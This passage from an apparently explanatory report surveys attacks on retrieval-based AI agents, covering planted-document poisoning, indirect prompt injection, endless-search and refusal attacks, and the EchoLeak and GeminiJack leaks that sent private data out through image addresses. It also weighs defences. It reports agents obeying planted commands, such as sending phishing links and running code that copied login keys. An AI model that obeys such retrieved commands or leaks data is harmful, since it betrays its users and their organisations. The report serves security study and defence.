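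A single false document often fails to divert the agent because the user's question is still in the context and the agent can return to it. In one run, the user asked whether the plants Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids, and a planted document disputed the premise. The agent noted the conflicting information, returned to the question and searched for the second plant. In the corresponding KidnapRAG run, the agent adopted a new search as its task and never returned to the user's question.

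The study assumes an attacker who can publish pages and use the agent like any other customer, including reading any reasoning and search queries the service displays. The attacker has no access to the model, its instructions or the retriever. The study also assumes that the search system has indexed the planted pages.

Choi and colleagues tested two scaffolds. ReAct's only actions were search and finish, so it is a retrieval-only agent with a thin scaffold, though its models had 32 and 70 billion parameters. WebThinker is a more elaborate scaffold for models trained to reason at length. Each test used 100 multi-step questions from one of three datasets. This table gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the percentages of questions answered correctly without and with the attack.

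| Scaffold and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% (68 → 20) | 66% (32 → 8) | 54% (60 → 9) |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% (75 → 20) | 78% (38 → 1) | 62% (54 → 9) |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% (71 → 35) | 57% (23 → 7) | 46% (57 → 29) |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% (68 → 46) | 53% (17 → 8) | 39% (58 → 20) |

The sequence of the documents matters as well as their content. Merging them into one cut the attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 39% to 12% for Qwen and from 51% to 6% for QwQ. Leading an agent away from its question can also be enough to make it answer wrongly. When the last document was left out, the attacker's answer never appeared, but Qwen still got only 24% of the questions right.

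These success rates somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness. Choi and colleagues tried five chain lengths and reported the most successful one for each combination of model and dataset. For QwQ on HotpotQA, the rates ranged from 19% to 51% depending on chain length. The attack also worked less well when the attacker could not see the agent's reasoning. In that test, which covered only WebThinker, the rates were 30 to 38% for QwQ and 23 to 33% for DeepSeek.

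A bigger problem is that the target answer in the main experiment was the same harmful phrase for every question, and the last document contained an instruction to output it. The attack is therefore partly a prompt injection, and a user who asked about orchids would notice that something was wrong. PoisonedRAG succeeded in at most 10% of cases in this comparison, far below its results against an agent in 2024. The phrase probably explains part of the difference, since Yang and colleagues found that agents seldom adopt an answer of the wrong type. Choi and colleagues' results are good evidence that a chain of documents can take over a search, but weaker evidence that it makes a plausible falsehood more convincing.

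Three defences had uneven effects on HotpotQA. The sandwich defence repeats the task after the retrieved text, spotlighting marks that text as untrusted, and RAGDefender filters out suspicious passages before the model reads them.

| Model | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39% | 28% | 28% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64% | 66% | 22% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 18% | 17% | 10% |
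| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% | 14% | 20% | 4% |

RAGDefender worked well for the two WebThinker models. With it, QwQ answered 67% of the questions correctly, close to its 71% without an attack. But it did not help Qwen, the smaller of the two models in the plain search-and-finish agent.

### One document per question

An attacker who can plant only one document cannot build a chain of documents or outnumber the genuine sources. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studied attacks with one planted text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same limit and presented each falsehood as an update, so the accepted answer seemed out of date. This exploits a preference for newer information, which operators want an agent to have.

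The researchers tested four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model retrieved five passages in a single search and then answered. The attack succeeded on 86 to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80% from HotpotQA and 61 to 63% from MS-MARCO.

On MS-MARCO, a planted document appeared in the results for only 66% of the questions. Dividing the attack's success rates by 0.66 gives 92 to 95%, so the models nearly always gave the attacker's answer when they received a planted document, and most attacks that failed did so because the retriever didn't return one.

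It was hardly an obstacle on the other two datasets, partly because their collections were small. The Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, and the researchers added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of what the retriever could find was false. The planted share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO.

The results also vary from run to run. A second test with the same model, retriever and number of passages gave 71% on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main test. That gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of at most 11 points over the best rival attack. The experiment shows that one document can mislead a small model, but it doesn't establish which attack is strongest. Lu and colleagues did not test an agent that can search again.

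### True facts in a misleading tone

A planted document may not need to contain a false answer. *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (Zhou and Wang, 2025) changes a document's tone but keeps its names, dates and places correct. The rewritten document is either hesitant, implying that everything needs more checking, or overconfident, implying that nothing does. The agents received five documents, one of them rewritten this way.

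With the hesitant text, a ReAct agent running on GPT-4.1 used 4,300 tokens per HotpotQA question instead of 2,100, while its accuracy barely changed, from 84% to 83%. An agent that also criticises its own work went from 4,500 tokens to 13,100. With the overconfident text, a ReAct agent running on Qwen3-32B used slightly fewer tokens, and its accuracy on FEVER fell from 72% to 55%.

Hesitant text mainly wastes money and time, while overconfident text causes errors. A step limit would cap the waste but wouldn't keep an agent from stopping too early.

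It's debatable whether the rewritten documents stay factually true. If a date of birth is well documented, a page that calls the documentation fragmentary makes a false claim about the evidence. An ordinary fact-checker would probably miss this because the date itself is right. A detector for hidden instructions flagged none of the rewritten documents, and paraphrasing them did not remove the misleading tone.

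Zhou and Wang instead monitor the agent with software that tracks how much its queries repeat, how confident its thoughts sound and how far it drifts from the subject. When set to catch 95% of attacked runs, the software raised a false alarm in 6.2% of normal runs, compared with 42% for a simple count of steps. Zhou and Wang did not test it against an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

The evidence for this attack is preliminary. The paper reports that self-confidence fell below zero, although its formula cannot produce a negative number. Its appendix postpones implementation details until "the experiments are finalized".

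### Who can add a document

All these attacks require the attacker to put text where the retriever will find it. On the open web, anyone can publish a page. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. To plant text in a company's closed index, an attacker would need to be an insider or have obtained an insider's access.

An agent may not find a published page, because a commercial search engine may index a new site slowly, rank it low or remove it. The retrievers in these experiments scored only the match between query and text, so they resemble an internal document search more than Google.

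A large corpus offers little protection against planted documents. When Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, it still succeeded on 94 to 100% of the questions. A planted document competes only with the few genuine ones that closely match the query, so millions of pages on other subjects don't affect its rank.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, every model was most vulnerable on MuSiQue, which had the smallest collection (about 48,000 documents, compared with 5.2 million for HotpotQA). But MuSiQue's questions are also harder, so size may not be the reason. Lu and colleagues expanded their HotpotQA collection to as many as 100,000 genuine documents and found that ToxicRAG's success varied less with collection size than an older attack's did.

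A small collection can be realistic, as with the travel assistant's 2,000 documents. A collection in which a third or half of the documents are planted is much less realistic.

The attacker also has to anticipate the question. This is easier for hotel limits, which travelling employees often ask about, than for an unusual research question. Predicting the exact wording matters less. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions before searching, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA.

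### Checking where a document came from

A document's provenance is the record of who wrote it, when, and how it entered the corpus. Provenance is a promising basis for a defence because a skilled attacker can imitate a genuine document's style more easily than its history. Filters that look for strange text did poorly against the PoisonedRAG attack, whose planted texts were fluent, and a duplicate filter had no effect.

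Little research has been done on provenance. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 64 studies of attacks and 56 of defences. Of the attacks, 42 begin by corrupting the corpus, but only four of the defences begin by protecting or tracing its contents. Two of those four trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible, which helps an operator clean up the corpus but not the user who has already received the answer. The exact counts are uncertain because the researchers used a language model to screen the literature, but the imbalance is too large to be a screening error.

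Labels on sources hardly change which claims models accept, so the software has to act on provenance directly, as MIRAGE does with its trust scores for types of site. Such scores would count against a new page on an unknown site, but a malicious edit to an encyclopedia would get the encyclopedia's high score. To catch such edits, an operator also needs to know who made the latest change to the page.

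A signature or an edit history also can't show that a statement is true. If an authorised employee enters the wrong hotel limit, the signature and edit history will still be valid.

### Agreement between sources

Another defence is to compare several sources and distrust any claim that appears in only one. RobustRAG, which Xu and colleagues describe in their survey, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage cannot affect how the model reads the others.

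For some questions, this method provably gives the correct answer whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of planted passages stays within a set limit. This guarantee covered 69 to 71% of questions on a multiple-choice test, but only 31 to 38% when the questions had no answer options.

The guarantee holds only if genuine evidence outweighs false evidence. PoisonedRAG often filled all five places in the results with planted passages, leaving no genuine ones to outweigh them. KidnapRAG leads the agent to a subject on which every document is planted, so all the sources there would support the attacker's claim. A check that looks at one search at a time would miss this. Detecting it would require comparing the final answer with the user's original question and the results of earlier searches.

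Counting sources can produce wrong answers even without an attack. When the travel company changes its hotel limit, the new policy is one document, and a dozen old trip reports may still mention the previous limit. A majority vote would then pick the outdated figure. Copies cause a similar problem, because ten websites that repeat one press release should count as one source. Agreement is better evidence when the sources are independent, and checking that requires knowing where their information came from.

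Most defences have also had easy opponents. Xu and colleagues found that few researchers tested theirs against attackers who knew how the defence worked.

### Limits on who may edit

If an attacker cannot add or change documents in the corpus, the agent cannot retrieve a planted one, however easily it would mislead the model. None of these experiments tested restricted editing directly, but the conclusion follows from how the attacks work. An operator can apply such a restriction to a closed index but not to the open web, where the nearest equivalent is a list of approved sites.

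Limiting how many documents each person can add is less effective. When Lu and colleagues allowed PoisonedRAG only one document per question, it succeeded in 22 to 46% of cases, about half its previous rate or less. But ToxicRAG still succeeded in 61 to 91% of cases under the same limit. The limit makes it harder for false documents to outnumber genuine ones, but it gives little protection against a single convincing document.

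The travel company could keep its current policy and annexes in a separate collection that only two or three people can edit, with a second person approving each change. The assistant would answer questions about limits and approvals from that collection alone. It could still search team pages for restaurant tips, where a planted falsehood would do less damage. If an employee with ordinary access posted a false claim about a €400 limit, the assistant would never retrieve it when someone asked how much a hotel may cost.

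## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A planted page about a €400 hotel limit succeeds only if the model treats it as true. A planted document can also contain a command, which succeeds if the retriever returns the document and the model follows the command. Greshake and colleagues described this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in 2023. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits them and an earlier paper by Perez and Ribeiro with distinguishing it from direct prompt injection, in which the user types the command.

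### What a command can change

A model may follow an instruction in a search result because nothing in the architecture ranks it below the operator's instructions. If the model follows it, its next reasoning step may restate the instruction as part of its own plan. The context then contains the instruction twice, and a filter that checks only retrieved text will miss the second copy.

In a retrieval-only agent, a command can affect every part of the work:

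| What the command changes | Example with the travel assistant |
|---|---|
| The answer | It tells the employee that the limit in Lisbon is €400. |
| The next query | It looks up a hotel chain chosen by the attacker and never searches for the approval rule. |
| Which sources it ignores | It treats the current travel policy as withdrawn. |
| Whether it answers | It tells the employee that it cannot help. |
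| How long it searches | It keeps asking for more results until it reaches its step limit. |

A false page about hotel limits affects only questions about hotel limits. A command can affect any run in which the retriever returns it.

### Refusing to answer and searching without end

*Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, describes attacks that make an agent stop early or keep working forever. The study lists no preconditions for either kind, so an agent needs no special permissions to be vulnerable.

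An agent that obeys an attacker's command to stop early looks much like one that found nothing. An employee who asks about the travel policy sees the same short apology in both cases. To detect the attack, someone has to check the log, which shows that the search returned the policy before the agent stopped.

Endless searching costs money. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) tests tool results that keep a document-search agent requesting further pages. Each result stays in the context, so the operator pays for the model to read it again at every later step. If the instructions and question take up *b* tokens and each result adds *m*, then over *n* calls the model reads

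n·b + m·n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

Suppose the travel assistant has b = 1,000 and m = 500. Its normal run of four calls uses 7,000 tokens. A run of 30 calls uses 247,500, about 35 times as many for 7.5 times the calls. (A discount for repeated text would narrow the gap.)

A step limit caps the loss when an attack keeps an agent searching, but below the limit the attack is hard to recognise. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that research agents normally look further into a subject. A long run also doesn't prove that a document contained a command, because the attacker may have tampered with the retriever. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker does this so that the retriever selects passages that keep the agent searching.

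### Whether the retriever returns the command

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection skipped the hardest step, which is getting the malicious text retrieved. These tests measured only whether the agent obeyed the text once it was retrieved. In some, the user asked the agent to deal with the latest email, which was the malicious one. In others, the collection contained only the malicious text, or the user's question had to include special words.

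Chang and colleagues therefore measured retrieval separately. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and planted one document per question. The simulated attacker knew the question and could send text to the retriever's embedding model, but could not read the collection or see inside any model. They measured Recall@5, here the share of questions whose planted document was among the first five results.

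A document that contained only the command never ranked among the top five results in any collection. After the attacker prepared the document for the retriever, it ranked in the top five for nearly every question in most collections and for more than 80% of questions in the two hardest. Preparing a document cost as little as $0.21 per question.

As in Zou and colleagues' attack, the size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack was more likely to fail when the genuine documents closely matched the question. In one medical collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the question, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the average was 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 when it failed. The travel assistant is vulnerable because perhaps two or three of its 2,000 documents cover the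 approval rule, so an attacker's document would have little competition for the remaining places in the results.

Using a stronger embedding model did not help against the attack. Chang and colleagues tested eight models on a collection of financial questions, and the attack's success rate was close to 100% on all of them when the attacker and the retriever used the same model. When they used different models, the results varied widely. Documents prepared with a small Qwen model reached the first five results in only 10% of cases when the retriever used OpenAI's model, while documents prepared with OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the eight. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret therefore gives an operator some protection, though an attacker may guess it.

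Three defences at the retrieval stage (rewording the question, filtering out unnatural text and masking random words) failed once the attacker took them into account. The study did not test retrievers that combine embeddings with keyword search or that rerank their results, and either might resist the attack better.

### The email archive

Chang and colleagues then tested the whole attack on the email archive of Enron, the American energy company. They chose an employee with more than 50 sent and 50 received emails, had a language model write ten questions that this person might often ask, and planted one email per question. The agent could search the archive, send email, look up contacts and run Python code. In a second version, several agents divided the work.

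Each test covered the ten questions five times. These are the success rates for the preparation that worked best in most of the tests:

| Result of the attack | Tools needed beyond retrieval | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the attacker's answer | None | 16% | 4% |
| It sends an email with a phishing link | Sending email | 84% | 74% |
| It sends an email that passes the command on | Sending email | 18% | 64% |
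| It sends a phishing link to every contact | Contact list, sending email | 98% | 84% |
| It runs the attacker's code | Running code | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs the attacker's code | Running code | 80% | 36% |

The study's most prominent result is the 80% in the last row, where the code copied the user's private login keys to the attacker. A retrieval-only agent could only give the attacker's answer, which was the least successful attack for GPT-4o-mini and among the least successful for GPT-4o. The models mostly did not follow the command, even though the retriever returned the planted email for every question in that test. The 16% is eight runs out of 50, and OpenAI released both models in 2024, so it is only a rough guide to what a newer agent would do.

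GPT-4o almost never ran the code when working alone. Chang and colleagues think the team of agents ran it because the agent that runs code received it from a trusted teammate and saw neither the email nor the user's question.

Measuring retrieval and obedience separately shows where an attack fails. With an older preparation method, the email with the phishing link was among the first five results in 56% of cases, and GPT-4o sent the link in 38%. Assuming GPT-4o sent the link only when the email was retrieved, it obeyed in 68% (0.38/0.56) of the cases in which it received the command. With the newer method, the retriever always returned the email, and GPT-4o obeyed 84% of the time.

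Both probabilities depend on the attacker's wording, however. When the researchers assumed perfect retrieval and used the command without preparation, GPT-4o-mini ran the code in 4% of cases, compared with 22% in the full attack. Imperfect retrieval can't raise an attack's success rate, so the preparation must also have made the model more likely to run the code, perhaps because the email looked more relevant to the question. Tests that put a plain command straight into the context can therefore understate the danger as well as overstate it.

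### Small open models

Small open models followed planted instructions much more often in a simpler experiment. Chang and colleagues tested 11 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, ranging from under 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model received a question and five retrieved documents. A planted document told the model to ignore the others and give a fixed one-word answer. The attack succeeded nearly every time for most combinations of model and document collection. It succeeded less often on MS MARCO, mainly because the retriever for that collection returned the planted document less often.

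Larger models were no safer than small ones in this test, and models with instruction tuning were generally more vulnerable than those without it. The second result makes sense, since instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions in its input.

These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4o-mini's 4%, because the small models retrieved once and answered, while GPT-4o-mini worked as an agent that could reword the question and search again. But models also differed widely in Dong and colleagues' web-search tests, which used the same agent scaffold for every model. GPT-4.1-mini usually followed injected instructions, and GPT-5 never did. Anyone who builds a lightweight agent on a small open model should assume that it will follow commands in documents until a test shows otherwise.

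### How well current models resist

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection tested its open model Beam and ten others as agents with tools such as email. Each test run contained one malicious message in a tool's output, for example asking the agent to forward a security code to an outside address. The message followed the same template for every model, and the attacker had one attempt per run. Reflection adapted the tasks from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo (949 attacked runs per model) and AgentDyn (560 runs). This table gives attack success rates for seven of the models:

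| Model | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | 3.6% → 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% → 0.5% | 10.0% → 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% → 5.2% | 38.6% → 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% → 1.1% | 45.4% → 4.6% |

(The arrows run from no defence to an added instruction that tool output is data.)

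Several current models almost never fell for this message. With no successes in 949 runs, the true success rate is probably below 3/949, or about 0.3%. This bound applies only to this message and these tasks. According to Reflection, the results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025, with live feedback on each attempt that let them adapt. Participants could see the conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could put their text straight into the context. To succeed, they usually also had to keep the final answer from revealing the attack. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models.

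These rates look low, but an attacker needs only one success. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.5% and n = 200, this is 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some scenarios are harder than others. But the formula shows why the success rate per scenario can be high even when the success rate per attempt is low.

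Beam's results show the same contrast. Gray Swan, the security company behind the contest, attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that revises its text and may try up to 200 times per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. (Gray Swan had trained the attacker on Claude models, so other models' results under the same attack may not be comparable with Claude's.)

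The adaptive results are the better guide for the travel company because an employee who plants a document can also use the assistant, see whether the command worked and edit the document. Once the command works, it may affect everyone who asks a similar question. If 500 employees ask one and the assistant obeys 2% of the time, about ten will get the attacker's answer.

Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applies two judging methods to 14,560 runs of one agent program. The rate of full success was similar under both, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rate of partial success was 2.0% under one method and 7.3% under the other.

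#### Tests closer to a retrieval-only agent

Most of these tests count actions that a retrieval-only agent cannot take, such as forwarding a code. They measure how readily a model obeys hidden instructions, but a model that refuses to forward a password might still obey a less conspicuous instruction to recommend a certain hotel.

Luo and colleagues tested something closer to this in 3,520 simulated runs of agents that research a question and write a report. Prompt injection was "nearly ineffective" at promoting the attacker's choice. Pages that contained no command and only introduced an invented criterion for comparing the options made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16 to 28% of reports. Together with the 4% and 16% from the Enron experiment, this suggests that misleading content is a bigger threat than commands to a retrieval-only agent built on a strong model. The results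 for small open models suggest that commands are still a serious threat to agents built on them.

### Training a model to rank instructions

One defence is to train the model to give instructions different authority depending on their source. In an instruction hierarchy, the operator's instructions take priority over the user's, and both take priority over anything in a tool's output. StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that Luo and colleagues describe, train a model to follow only instructions in a designated part of its input. Reflection used related training for Beam. In one set of exercises, it placed explicit constraints in the developer's message for 70% of the exercises and in the user's message for the rest. It also included prompt injection among its safety exercises.

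The low rates for models such as Kimi K3 show that a model can be highly resistant to a familiar attack without added defence. None of Reflection's messages worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while 17.9% and 10.0% worked on its predecessor. A new version of a model can therefore behave very differently, though the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. Training against injection doesn't guarantee a leading result, since five of the ten other models did better on both sets of tasks than Beam, which had such training.

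Adaptive attackers still succeed. In the contest, attacks succeeded notably less often against the Claude and GPT models than against the other model families, including SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist injection. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time.

Models learn to rank instructions more easily when the sources clearly conflict. If the travel assistant's operator tells it to follow company policy, a planted document presented as company policy does not openly contradict that instruction. The model then has to judge whether the document is genuine, and ranking instructions cannot determine that.

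### Marking retrieved text as data

An operator who cannot retrain a model can add marks around retrieved text or instruct the model to treat it only as information. Under Reflection's instruction, tool output may supply facts for the user's task but may not determine what the agent does next. This instruction lowered the attack success rate on the AgentDojo tasks from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Beam's completion rate on ordinary tasks changed little with the instruction, falling by 1.0 point on one set and rising by 1.7 on the other, where a single task is worth about 1.7 points.

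A company could add such an instruction in minutes, and for a weak model the benefit is large. But Reflection used the same attack with and without the instruction, so it did not test an attack adapted to the instruction. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a preventive instruction cut the success rate of an established attack on one model from 37.6% to 14.4%, but a newer attack succeeded 55.4% of the time without the instruction and 56.9% with it.

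Marking also worked unevenly against the chains of planted documents in Choi and colleagues' experiment, helping Llama far more than Qwen. The model has to interpret the marks, so their effect depends on how it was trained.

### Detecting commands before the model reads them

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks retrieved text and removes or blocks anything that looks like a command. Because it doesn't depend on the main model's ability to resist, it is attractive for an agent built on a small model. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, a detector outperformed the preventive instruction on the same model, reducing the success rate of the established attack from 37.6% to 7.4% and of the newer one from 55.4% to 12.4%.

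The remaining 12.4% means that about one attack in eight still succeeds, and the attack was not necessarily designed to fool this detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that attackers can bypass many proposed prompt-injection defences by adapting to them. Its experiments include a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences on AgentDojo tasks, with prize money for the shortest successful prompts. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that attacks can get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A developer who sees such a figure should ask whether anyone tried to break the defence after learning how it worked.

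A detector for the travel assistant also has to allow the ordinary instructions in a travel policy. If it is too sensitive, it would remove the policy that the employee needs, but making it too lenient would let through a hidden command written in the same style.

Even a perfect detector of commands would miss a document that contains none, which is why injection detection failed against the invented criterion in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Asking the agent to verify what it read reduced the attack's success but made the reports noticeably less useful. Tagging each piece of evidence with its origin kept the reports useful, but an attacker could get around the tags by spreading the criterion across several sites.

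## EchoLeak and GeminiJack: assistants that read documents and leaked data

Most experiments with hidden commands measured what an agent told its user or what it did with tools such as email. In 2025, security researchers showed that an assistant could also leak private documents to an outsider while only searching and answering. Aim Security found one such flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Noma Security found another, GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise. Both assistants are large commercial products, so they aren't lightweight in either sense, but the attacks relied almost entirely on features that a retrieval-only agent also has.

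### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of a vulnerability in Copilot. Copilot could search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, but only people inside the organisation could ask it questions.

An attacker could reach Copilot without querying it, because Copilot searches employees' mailboxes and anyone can send an employee an email. Aim Security's test email contained instructions that Copilot would follow, and Microsoft's detector for injected commands did not block it. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect because their instructions can pass for ordinary requests to the human recipient.

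The employee did not have to open the email. When she later asked Copilot about a subject that the email seemed to cover, the retriever returned the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put private text from its context into a web address in its answer. In the first version of the attack, the address belonged to a link, and the attacker received the text only if she clicked it. The final version, which security researchers call a zero-click attack, used an image address instead. Browsers load images automatically, so the attacker received the text as soon as the answer appeared on her screen.

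Microsoft had defences against both versions. Copilot deleted outside links from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. But the filter missed some links, and the list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. Such a list limits a leak only if none of the sites on it passes the data on. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a similar weakness in a coding assistant, which sent code and access-key data to an outside service that its default settings approved.

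The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the chat and any documents it had retrieved.

According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Accounts of the fix are vague. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some answers.

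There is no sign that a real attacker used EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the official record, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation three days after the disclosure. That entry cannot rule out a theft that nobody noticed. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence because the company ran the service.

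The same record contains two severity scores, neither of which measures actual harm. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both organizations assumed that an attacker needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the flawed component and a small risk of altered data.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a deployed AI system. This wording can mislead, because although the product was real, the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral also write that private disclosure prevented harm.

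### GeminiJack

Gemini Enterprise is Google's set of AI tools for companies. An organisation chooses in advance which sources the tools may search, such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, those sources then remain available for every user's questions.

An attacker could add text to these sources by sending an email or a calendar invitation, or by sharing a document, and nobody had to open it. Later, an employee might ask for the company's budgets, and the retriever would return the attacker's text along with the real budgets. The assistant would follow the instructions in that text, search all the connected sources for subjects the attacker had chosen, and put the results into the address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, it would send the results to the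 attacker. The employee still received the information she had asked for, as SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* points out, so she had little reason to suspect anything.

The extra searches make GeminiJack more worrying than EchoLeak for an agent that works in a loop. In Ravia's account, EchoLeak took private text that was already in the context, so the employee's question and earlier chat largely determined what the attacker could get. GeminiJack let the attacker choose what the assistant searched for. A hidden command could also direct a retrieval-only agent's searches, so an employee who asks only harmless questions could still expose sensitive documents.

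Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, writes that a single injection could have taken years of email and entire document collections. This describes how much data the assistant could reach. Noma's video showed some information being stolen, but web servers commonly reject addresses longer than several thousand characters, so taking years of email through image addresses would have required a great many requests.

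Noma reported the flaw on the day it found it, but sources disagree on the date. Infosecurity Magazine gives June 2025, and SecurityWeek gives May. Paganini writes the date as "05/06/25", which can mean 5 June or 6 May and may explain the disagreement. Google confirmed receipt of the report in August. Noma and Google had resolved the problem by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, and Noma published its findings on 8 December.

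Google changed how Gemini Enterprise interacts with its retrieval and indexing systems, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a platform for building search services that had the same flaw. Noma wrote that the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. But Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model now resists commands in retrieved content or Google only blocked the route those commands used. The fix is unlikely to eliminate the confusion, because a language model's architecture doesn't separate instructions from content.

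The evidence on whether anyone exploited GeminiJack is weaker than for EchoLeak. Press accounts mention no real victims, but Google told SecurityWeek only that Noma's description was accurate and that Google had mitigated the flaw. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in an automated AI incident monitor, includes conflicting assessments of news coverage of the same disclosure. One classifies the flaw as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm, while another says it directly caused harm by leaking information. Incident counts based on such records could therefore include a researcher's demonstration as a theft.

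### How private text reached an outsider

Both attacks needed private documents and an outsider's text in the same context, and a way to send text out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment on Ravia's article. He describes EchoLeak as a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, so Aim Security's claim to a first is best understood as applying only to attacks that need no click.

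The earlier formula for an attack's success needs one more factor here:

P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(text gets out | obeyed)

If the retriever returns the attacker's document for half of the relevant questions, the model follows its instructions in 20% of those cases, and the browser always loads the image, then 10% of the relevant questions cause a leak. If the browser never loads outside images, no data leaks through that route.

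Retrieval can bring an attacker's text and private data together even when every access check works. Copilot searches with the employee's access rights, so it returns only documents she is allowed to read. An attacker who lacks those rights can still influence Copilot while it is using them. Suppose the travel company adds trip reports that only managers may open, some of which mention employees' medical needs. An employee without access to the reports plants a document about hotel approvals. When a manager asks about approvals, the assistant reads the planted document and can also search the restricted reports, because the manager may see them. If the answer appears in a browser that loads outside images, loading an image could send the medical details to the employee who planted the document.

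### Outbound channels of a retrieval-only agent

A retrieval-only agent cannot send messages, but several of its ordinary functions can send text to an outside server:

| Channel | What has to happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the answer | The user clicks it | Demonstrated on Copilot and Gemini |
| Image in the answer | The program that displays the answer loads it | Demonstrated on Copilot and Gemini Enterprise |
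| Address the agent fetches | The tool accepts addresses from outside a closed index | Demonstrated on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot |
| Wording of a search query | The agent puts private text into a query to an outside service | Inferred from how such tools work |

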